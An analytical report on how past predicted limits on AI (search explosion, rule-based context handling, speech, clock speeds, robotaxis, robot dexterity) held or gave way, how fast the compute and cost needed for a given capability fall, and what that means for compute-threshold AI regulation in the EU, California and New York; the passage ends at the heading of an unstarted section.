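In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a critical survey of AI by James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the same growth in the number of possibilities that chess and Go programmers faced. Many other AI programs faced it too, because they solved problems by trying sequences of steps until one worked.

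Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions at each step. A five-step plan then has 10⁵ possible versions, which a computer testing a million a second can check in a tenth of a second. A twenty-step plan has 10²⁰, which would take the same computer about three million years to check. A computer a thousand times as fast could plan only three steps further in the same time.

A program could therefore do well in a world of a few toy blocks and fail in an ordinary room. Lighthill thought successful programs depended mostly on knowledge people had built into them about one problem. He expected useful results from automating narrow industrial tasks and from computer models of the brain, but little from attempts to build general-purpose robots.

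Researchers were having the same trouble. Muehlhauser quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who recalled that AI at MIT was in a state of "explosive growth" in 1974, but that a few years later its powerful new methods did not seem to work on larger and more complicated problems. By some accounts, Lighthill's survey led the British government to stop funding AI research at all but two universities. Many researchers moved to expert systems, which applied hand-written rules in one narrow field. One of these, R1, was close to the narrow automation Lighthill had favoured. It configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

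The combinatorial explosion still stops any program that searches without guidance, which is why perfect chess remains as impractical as Shannon calculated. Game programs avoided it by ignoring most possibilities, and they beat the best players at chess 24 years after the survey and at Go 43 years after it.

### What Dreyfus got right

Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people rely on context to understand ambiguous language and on unconscious processes to recognise objects. He doubted that a computer following explicit rules could do the same.

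Armstrong and colleagues graded Dreyfus's 1965 paper highly and judged that he was right about ambiguity for the right reasons. He correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that decent chess computers were a long way off. He also described a cycle that AI went on to repeat, in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment.

Armstrong and colleagues marked Dreyfus down for taking his predictions to extremes. He had concluded that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers should think about "non-digital automata". By 2014, digital computers had beaten the best human chess players, translated most passages understandably and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay. Dreyfus later said that he had never called such achievements impossible. Armstrong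 and colleagues reject this because his 1965 paper strongly suggests that progress had a limit.

A careful reader in 1965 had good reasons to ignore Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI who was contradicting nearly everyone who had one. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop seemed far more reliable, but their forecast was much less accurate.

Dreyfus's diagnosis has held up since 2014 too. Nobody ever wrote a set of rules that handled context well. Although the neural networks that now handle it run on digital computers, they learn patterns their developers cannot state, which is closer to the unconscious recognition he described than to the programs he criticised.

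### Speech and the knowledge behind it

In 1969, John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, published *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a short letter in an acoustics journal. He accepted that machines could recognise small vocabularies under favourable conditions. He argued that they would need knowledge of the language to recognise ordinary conversation, because listeners use similar knowledge to fill in sounds they do not hear clearly. Nobody knew how to supply it. Pierce compared the field's appeal to that of extracting gold from the sea or going to the moon. Bell Labs stopped its own work on speech recognition for several years.

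The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that speech recognition became practical only in the last 20 years. Engineers dropped their explicit models of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and trained networks on recordings paired with the correct text. Pierce's limit therefore lasted about 35 years. Pierce was right that recognition needs knowledge of the language, but like Bar-Hillel, he did not foresee that a machine could learn it from examples.

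### The end of faster clocks

A processor's clock sets how fast it carries out its steps. IBM's PC AT of 1984 ran at 6 megahertz (million cycles a second), and Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3,800, more than 600 times as fast. In 2024 the fastest desktop chips reached about 6,200, only 1.6 times as fast as the Pentium 4.

Heat ended the rise. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

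P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. For decades, when engineers made transistors k times smaller in each dimension, C and V both fell by a factor of k and f could rise by k. Each transistor then used 1/k² as much power. Since k² times as many transistors fitted into the same area, the heat from each square millimetre stayed the same.

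By about 2005 engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak too much current when switched off. With the voltage fixed, a smaller transistor running at a faster clock speed uses as much power as the old one, so shrinking transistors by a factor of k multiplies the heat per square millimetre by k². A factor of 1.4 doubles the heat. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, and the industry turned to chips with several processors working side by side.

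Parallel chips help only if the work can be divided. If a share p of a program can run on n processors at once, the program speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

which is known as Amdahl's law. A program that is 95% divisible can never run more than 20 times as fast, however many processors it has. Neural networks such as AlexNet divide far better than that. In a later article, Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he credits the end of rapid shrinking with a golden era of chip design, won by companies that matched unusual designs to machine learning.

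The limit on clock speeds has held for two decades. It stopped the steady speed-up of programs that must work one step at a time, but a prediction in 2005 that AI would stall along with clock speeds would have been wrong.

### Forecasts that ignored the limits

Optimists often made the opposite mistake. Minsky denied making a 1970 forecast whose deadline was 1978, but he was hardly more cautious in 1967, when, according to Muehlhauser, he wrote that he was convinced that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines.

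The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1962 that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought going from there to a baby would take many times the expense, and going from a baby to Isaac Newton only a little more. He guessed that machines would reach this level and start improving themselves in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

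Moravec's date of about 2010 failed even though the hardware arrived early. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the brain's computing power at ten trillion operations a second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it by 2010. Virginia Tech's Macintosh cluster had reached that speed by 2004, but the knowledge that McCarthy had called the real obstacle was still missing.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, in part because they remembered the earlier excess of optimism. Later, companies that promised self-driving cars lost money because they were too optimistic. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts by major executives, dating from 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise started a regular driverless service in San Francisco, but suspended it in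 late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors closed the company a year later.

### Driverless cars with people behind them

Brooks published predictions with dates on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. He founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He now makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he competes for investment with the makers of humanoid robots. Many people thought his dates were very pessimistic, but he now considers them a little too optimistic overall.

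The most relevant predictions are below. Most are "no earlier than" dates, and Brooks himself judged the outcomes for care, delivery and homes in 2026.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that take passengers between any two points in part of a major US city | 2032 | in service, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 14 cities by September |
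| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | no solid demonstration of even one task |
| A robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | no plausible demonstration |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | no laboratory demonstration |
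| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | mostly research and demonstrations |

A "no earlier than" date counts as correct however late the technology arrives. Brooks's predictions can therefore be correct on his scorecard even if he was too optimistic, as he says he was about care for the elderly.

Brooks's clearest miss is the driverless taxi. By the end of 2024, Google's sister company Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 or later. Brooks does not count it, because remote staff tell the cars what to do when they get stuck, and other workers are paid about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. His objection is reasonable, since the executives of 2017 had promised cars that needed no such help. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks agreed to count services with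 remote operators towards his 50-city prediction, which he expected to pass anyway. By that standard, he was about eight years too pessimistic about San Francisco.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, up 50% in a year. Figures from the state's regulator show that remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times from July to September, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 200 miles. Brooks had written that cars were believed to need help every few miles. The two figures may measure different things, since a car can request advice without the request counting as a remote-assistance stop.

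On average, that is about 73 stops an hour across California. If each took five minutes, about six people could handle them, for some 50,000 rides a day. The difficulty comes when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes requested confirmation from a person, and the requests piled up until waiting cars blocked junctions. Remote help per mile also stayed flat between the second and third quarters of 2026, so Waymo was not visibly reducing its dependence on people.

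Ride counts show other problems less clearly. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 after several safety incidents. Its cars drove nearly half their California miles that summer without a passenger. Its reported collision rate, however, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters with comparable figures.

Brooks has already marked his 50-city prediction as correct, which may be premature. He assumed that Waymo would grow from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then need to quintuple in a year, but Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported 14 cities at the start of September. If Waymo keeps adding the same number of cities each month, it will have about 32 at the end of 2027 and Brooks will be right, but if it keeps the same percentage growth, it will pass 50 well before then. Some of the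 openings were gradual, and San Diego and Tampa did not open to everyone until mid-October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Denver will also test the cars in regular snow, which the ten cities in Waymo's earlier plans rarely or never get.

### Hands that cannot feel

Household robots have made much less progress than cars, and Brooks thinks the main reason is touch. He argues that in machine learning's great successes with speech, images and text, engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech programs divide sound into short slices and frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering that keep what a listener needs. Image networks look for the same pattern in every part of a grid, a design modelled on the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models split text into tokens. Nobody has a comparable technology for touch, because people have never been able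 to record a touch, send it somewhere and play it back.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Brooks concludes that companies such as Tesla and Figure, which train humanoid robots on videos of people working, are collecting the wrong data. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

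The videos support only the weaker conclusion that fingertip touch made the task much quicker but was not strictly necessary. The woman still lit the match, using her eyes and the sense of force in her muscles.

Robot experiments give better evidence that touch matters. *RealDexUMI* (2026) reports that a robot hand succeeded 88.75% of the time across eight tasks with touch sensing and 70% without it. The success rate fell most on tasks such as inserting a plug, where a camera cannot easily show whether two objects are touching.

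*Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) tested Brooks's point about preparing the data. It ran π0.5, a robot-control model, on two kinds of hand without touch, with raw touch readings, and with touch readings that a separate network had converted into a more useful form.

| Hand | No touch | Raw touch readings | Processed touch readings |
|---|---|---|---|
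| Sharpa Wave (20 tasks) | 47.6% | 56.7% | 68.6% |
| XHand1 (6 tasks) | 49.7% | 48.0% | 74.2% |

Raw readings did not improve the second hand's success rate, while processed ones raised it by half. Brooks was therefore right that touch needs its own processing. But the experiment came only 14 months after his article, and a network had learned the processing from data. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) is even harder to reconcile with his pessimism. It tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra with guidance drawn from expert demonstrations but no robot-specific training. The model averaged 93.8% success on five tasks that depend on contact. On one of them, inserting an object into a hole, touch raised success from 31% to 99%.

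Robots still lag far behind people on less controlled tasks. In *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026), a robot hand picking up a large variety of real objects by touch alone succeeded 27% of the time. People pick up objects this way whenever they take keys out of a pocket. Like Brooks, the University of Oxford's *The science of human touch* argues that machines are unlikely to reach human competence in the physical world if they rarely feel it.

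The hands themselves may be the harder problem. *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that fitting everything a hand needs into a human-sized one makes it very fragile, very expensive or both, and that such hands are for now good only for research and demonstrations. Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, told the magazine that many designs sacrifice reliability or ease of manufacture.

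Warehouses have worked around the limits of robotic hands, much as chip makers worked around the limit on clock speeds. Suction cups now pick goods out of jumbled piles far better than any jointed hand, and shippers have changed their packaging to suit them, but neither change helps a robot that has to wash an elderly person.

### How long each limit lasted

| Limit | Warning | How long it held | What ended it |
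|---|---|---|---|
| Too many possibilities to search | Lighthill, 1973 | 24 years for champion chess, 43 for Go | pruning and faster chips, then learned judgement |
| Explicit rules cannot handle context | Dreyfus, 1965 | about 50 years | networks trained on large amounts of data |
| Speech recognition needs knowledge of the language | Pierce, 1969 | about 35 years | learning from recordings and text |
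| Heat stops clocks from getting much faster | chip makers, about 2005 | still holds | parallel chips avoid it for many tasks |
| Driverless taxis need human help | Brooks, 2018 | still holds | remote staff make the service workable |
| Robot hands lack human dexterity | Brooks, 2018 | still holds | suction cups avoid it for some goods |

These cases cannot show how long engineering limits last on average, because they were chosen because their limits lasted. They are also not independent. The limits that Lighthill, Dreyfus and Pierce described gave way largely because computers became fast enough to learn from examples what nobody could write down as rules. The same change ended Rosenblatt's limit in vision and Bar-Hillel's in translation. Counting these as five separate breakthroughs would exaggerate how often a new method revives a stalled field.

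Most of the warnings are still true of the methods they described. Exhaustive search still becomes infeasible as problems grow, and hand-written rules still fail on ordinary language. The limits on processor clock speeds and robot hands have lasted partly because they involve heat, materials and wear, which more training data does not change. Self-driving cars' need for remote help looks less permanent, because it depends mostly on how well software handles rare situations. Waymo's rate of remote help per mile will show whether the software is getting better at this.

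## Why do the resources a task needs keep falling, and how fast?

When an old limit was overcome, it was usually because someone changed the method. The computing, memory or data a task needs depends on how a machine does it. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, greatly reduced the computation that chess search needed on the same machine. In most constraint arguments, people measured what the method of the day needed and treated that amount as fixed. This amounts to setting r, the factor by which the requirement falls each year, to 1 in the formula for closing a gap. Researchers have since tried to measure r for AI, and the ranges they report run from 1.1 to about 300.

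### AlexNet for a forty-fourth of the computing

The simplest way to measure r is to fix a level of performance and record the least compute that reaches it at each date. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less training compute to match AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Moore's law gave an 11-fold gain over the same period, and the two together cut the cost of training to that level nearly 500-fold.

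The measured gain depends on how inefficiently the original system was trained. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training images instead of 90, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a smaller gain of 30-fold.

The fall is harder to measure for language models, because companies often keep their training compute secret and tests become too easy within a few years. Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected four estimates of how fast the compute needed falls, mostly for pretraining. Their central values are 3, 3, 6 and 16-fold a year. The uncertainty within each estimate is as large as the differences between them. One of the 3-fold estimates, from a 2024 study by Ho and others, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64-fold.

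Some researchers track the compute that models need to reach a fixed score, which leaves them with very few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 240-million-fold in a year, which is implausible. Others fit a statistical model to all the data, but have to make false assumptions, such as that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Ho's best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is that the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

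### Changes that pay off only at scale

The 2024 study estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. To look for the inventions behind it, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small networks and changed one component at a time. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the move from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlapped. Even with published estimates for changes the group did not test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

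The missing gains seem to come from changes that help more as training runs get larger. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as C^(−a) with the old design and as C^(−b) with the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. The compute saved by switching is then

gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

and it grows with C. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The group extrapolated this trend to 10²² FLOP, about the size of a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers was worth 352-fold and a better balance between parameters and training text another 3.7-fold. Everything else added 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

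The extrapolation starts from networks with at most 29 million parameters and spans about five orders of magnitude, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The general finding still matters for constraint arguments because it means r depends on who is doing the training. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms gave perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware.

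### Better text

Some of what researchers count as better algorithms is better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that most of it is, but also saw signs that new designs and training methods were beginning to contribute more.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared how much compute newer text and newer model-building recipes save. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while switching recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection came from scrapes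 of the whole web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han found that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, but their figures show some overlap. Together, the improvements cut the resources needed 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate reductions gives 44-fold.

The experiment probably overstates the value of clean text for the largest models. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad pages, but a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. The experiment also understates the value of better training recipes, because it measures compute saved in small runs, and many of those recipes mattered because they kept very large runs from breaking down.

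### Paying elsewhere, or settling for less

Specialised hardware lowers the cost of a task without changing the number of operations it requires. Graphics chips did this for AlexNet, and the gains continue. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The measure of agent capacity also counts memory and communication between chips.

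Developers can also shift compute between training and inference. According to Patel and Han, they train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as the most compute-efficient recipe requires, so that each later answer takes less compute. Reasoning models shift compute to inference by writing much longer answers. Ho reports an estimate that early ones gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A shortage that affects only training or only inference is therefore easier to work around than one that affects both.

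Sometimes a model takes less compute to train because it learns from another model that has already been trained. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the original.

The largest savings may come from accepting a few more mistakes. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, estimate the saving from a scaling law. If a model's avoidable loss per token is A × C^(−α), and a question takes T tokens to answer, then for small errors

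error rate ≈ T × A × C^(−α)

so halving the error rate takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. With α at about 0.154, a published value for language models, that is roughly 90-fold, against 512-fold on Thompson and colleagues' trend for computer vision. By the same formula, going from 99% to 99.9% correct takes about three million times the compute. The formula treats mistakes on different tokens as independent and the method as fixed, so it is only a rough guide. But it shows how much a constraint argument can exaggerate by demanding near-perfection when users would accept less, as people did when they cited the size of the full chess tree against a program that only had to beat Kasparov.

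### What a test score costs

The price of an answer reflects all these effects combined. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

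The rate differed between tests, from 7-fold a year for some game puzzles to 19-fold for some mathematics. The decline also slowed with time. The price of a given score fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from a drop in the resources a task needs. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, raised the opposite problem, that AI companies sell at a loss and investors cover part of the cost.

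Other methods give very different rates of decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold a year on two mathematics tests, and of 10- to 1,000-fold for different levels of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 posted prices to the models' test scores and found that the price of a fixed level of quality fell only 2.1-fold a year. Zhu's rate probably differs from Roodman and Bye's partly because Zhu's index covers prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest option. Zhu also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than the price per token fell.

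The formula from the start of the report shows how much the choice of rate matters. Suppose a capability costs 1,000 times what anyone will pay for it. The two training rows below also include an assumed hardware improvement of 1.4-fold a year. Prices already reflect better hardware, so they need no such adjustment.

| Rate | Total yearly improvement | Years to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
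| Training compute, Gundlach and colleagues | 2.9-fold | 6.4 |
| Training compute, Ho's best guess | 14-fold | 2.6 |
| Price of a test score, Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 2.7 |
| Price at fixed quality, Zhu | 2.1-fold | 9.5 |
| Price of a completed task, Zhu | none | never |

A forecast based on a single rate could therefore give three years, almost ten years or never, depending on the rate chosen. For an argument about AI agents that do whole jobs, the cost of a completed task seems the most relevant measure, but it is also the least studied. Test scores are another source of error. When Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the yearly price trend shifted by an amount equal to two-thirds of the measured decline.

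### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers should plan for cheaper computing, because 70 years of AI research show that general methods that use more computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. In his view, most researchers work as if the computing available to them were constant, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve results. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing becomes available, and simpler methods overtake those that rely on built-in human knowledge.

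*A Better Lesson*, Brooks's reply within about a week, argued that people had only moved the human effort elsewhere. Image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computing. People also design the rest of the network, label the pictures and plan the training. Brooks wanted to judge a method by its total cost, including this labour and the electricity.

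The later measurements support both men. The transformer is a general method whose advantage grows with computing power, as Sutton would expect. But people designed it, and also worked out how to filter the text that gave Patel and Han their largest gain.

Brooks also argued that relying on ever more computing would make machine learning impractical, because Moore's law was slowing and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts. The power problem was real, but it did not stop driverless taxis from carrying passengers or phones from running language models.

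### Will small models catch up?

Neil Thompson, who led the 2020 forecast of computer vision's costs, has since argued that extra spending will matter less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare two developers. One always spends $1,000 on training, and the other starts there and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. With their scaling law, the gap in loss after t years is

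gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

where 0.85 is the avoidable loss at the start, 3.92 is the yearly growth in the small developer's effective compute (1.4 × 2.8), and 14 is the big developer's. The gap peaks at about 0.20 after three years and four months. After ten years it is down to 0.09, even though the big developer is then spending more than 300,000 times as much. Both models are approaching the same floor, and the big developer has little left to gain.

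The weak point is the assumption that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson co-wrote later the same year, found that small training runs gain much less. If the small developer's algorithms improved only 1.35-fold a year, the gap after ten years would be 0.30 instead of 0.09, and the big developer would stay well ahead for a long time. This is an extreme case, because the 1.35-fold rate comes from runs far smaller than $1,000 would buy.

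Whether a small gap in loss matters depends on how performance is measured. Fogelson and colleagues, again including Thompson, prove that the two developers' performance always converges if the measure has an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. If the measure has no upper limit, their performance converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, an extremely slow rate. In the paper's example, one software engineer checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a small model will eventually be good enough. Another wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible and will always prefer the bigger model.

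The evidence that cheaper and smaller models are catching up with the best ones is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been closing in on the best models on MMLU-Pro, but scores on that test have an upper limit. When they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed constant or growing. Their argument covers only models that learn from a fixed body of human text, and reinforcement learning may not follow the same curve. In a competition, even a slightly better model can win most of the time.

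### Cheaper is not the same as more capable

Any of these rates could slow down or speed up. Two changes produced most of the algorithmic gain that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for, and nobody knows when the next such change will come. Gains from better filtering of web data are also limited, because developers cannot keep filtering the same pages forever. Any gains that depend on scale would slow if training runs stopped growing. But progress can also speed up suddenly, as it did for OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain.

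Some measured progress would continue even if nobody invented anything. Mixture-of-experts transformers use about half the compute of ordinary transformers at any size, so their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers doesn't improve from year to year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs does improve, by 63% a year, because developers keep training larger models. A forecaster who extends the 63% into the future may be counting gains that today's models already have.

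A falling price is also weak evidence about what AI will do next. Researchers can measure the price of a score only after some model has reached it. Distillation can make that capability much cheaper, but Ho points out that it does not let a developer surpass the best existing model with the same compute. For a task that no model can do, the requirement is unknown, so the formula cannot be applied. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although a good score on graduate-level science questions cost almost nothing by then.

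## Can regulators count on advanced AI needing large data centres?

Falling requirements are a problem for governments because several now regulate AI models by the amount of computing used to train them. Their reasoning relies on a present engineering limit. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of scarce chips working together for months, so few organisations can do it. A government that knows where the chips are can therefore find out who is training such a model and set conditions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls large data centres an attractive lever for governing AI because they are easy to detect and a few companies own most of them.

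How easily regulators can spot a training run depends partly on how many chips and how much power it needs. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it does 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) takes about 29,000 chips. The chips and their cooling need roughly 50 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2,900 chips and 5 megawatts, which is much easier to overlook. A developer who can wait a year instead of 100 days needs just over a quarter as many chips.

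### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can contest this by showing what the model can and cannot do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission can also designate models itself. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act may apply even to a model that its developer never releases, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

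The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's RAISE Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold and counting method. In both states, the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's original version covered companies that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also dropped a clause about models distilled from frontier models.

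The US applies the same reasoning to other countries through export controls that limit which AI chips China can buy. About 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The controls are only part of the reason for this gap, since American companies also spend far more on data centres.

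An international agreement could work similarly. Countries would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would visit them and compare the declarations with chip sales and electricity use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes an initiative by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety, which the EU supports. The US government opposes international regulation.

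Inspectors would have to be very thorough in tracking AI chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. Inspectors who accounted for 99% of that stock would still miss the equivalent of 157,000 H100s, enough for five simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

Compute still has a great advantage as a legal test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. California's law directs the officials who review its definitions to favour tests that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify.

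### A fixed threshold and a falling requirement

Suppose that a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and that better methods divide this requirement by r every year. The requirement reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after

t = ln 10 / ln r

years. If r is 3, that takes 2.1 years. The table also shows how long a capability that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4, would stay above the American threshold.

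| Yearly fall in the requirement | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | From 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 1 year | 8 months |

The last column may even be too generous, because GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, barely at California's threshold.

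The laws also leave out some of the compute that makes a model capable. They count training but not inference, although reasoning models get part of their ability from writing longer answers. If a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, neither state's definition mentions the compute used to train the large one.

Legislators can revise a threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the legislature every year from January 2027, and New York's regulator must do the same from January 2028. But California's officials have to make sure that "frontier model" describes models at the frontier, which requires a higher threshold as the largest training runs grow. To keep covering a particular dangerous capability, they would instead need to lower the threshold as that capability comes to require less compute.

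A single threshold cannot serve both aims, because they soon require very different numbers. Consider a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, when the largest training runs are growing fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given capability is falling threefold a year. After two years, the threshold would need to be 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to follow the frontier, but 1.1 × 10²⁵, about 225 times lower, to follow a fixed capability.

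The California Legislature targeted frontier models to avoid burdening smaller companies. It acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. The EU's approach is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it first has to learn that the model is dangerous.

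### Training without one big site

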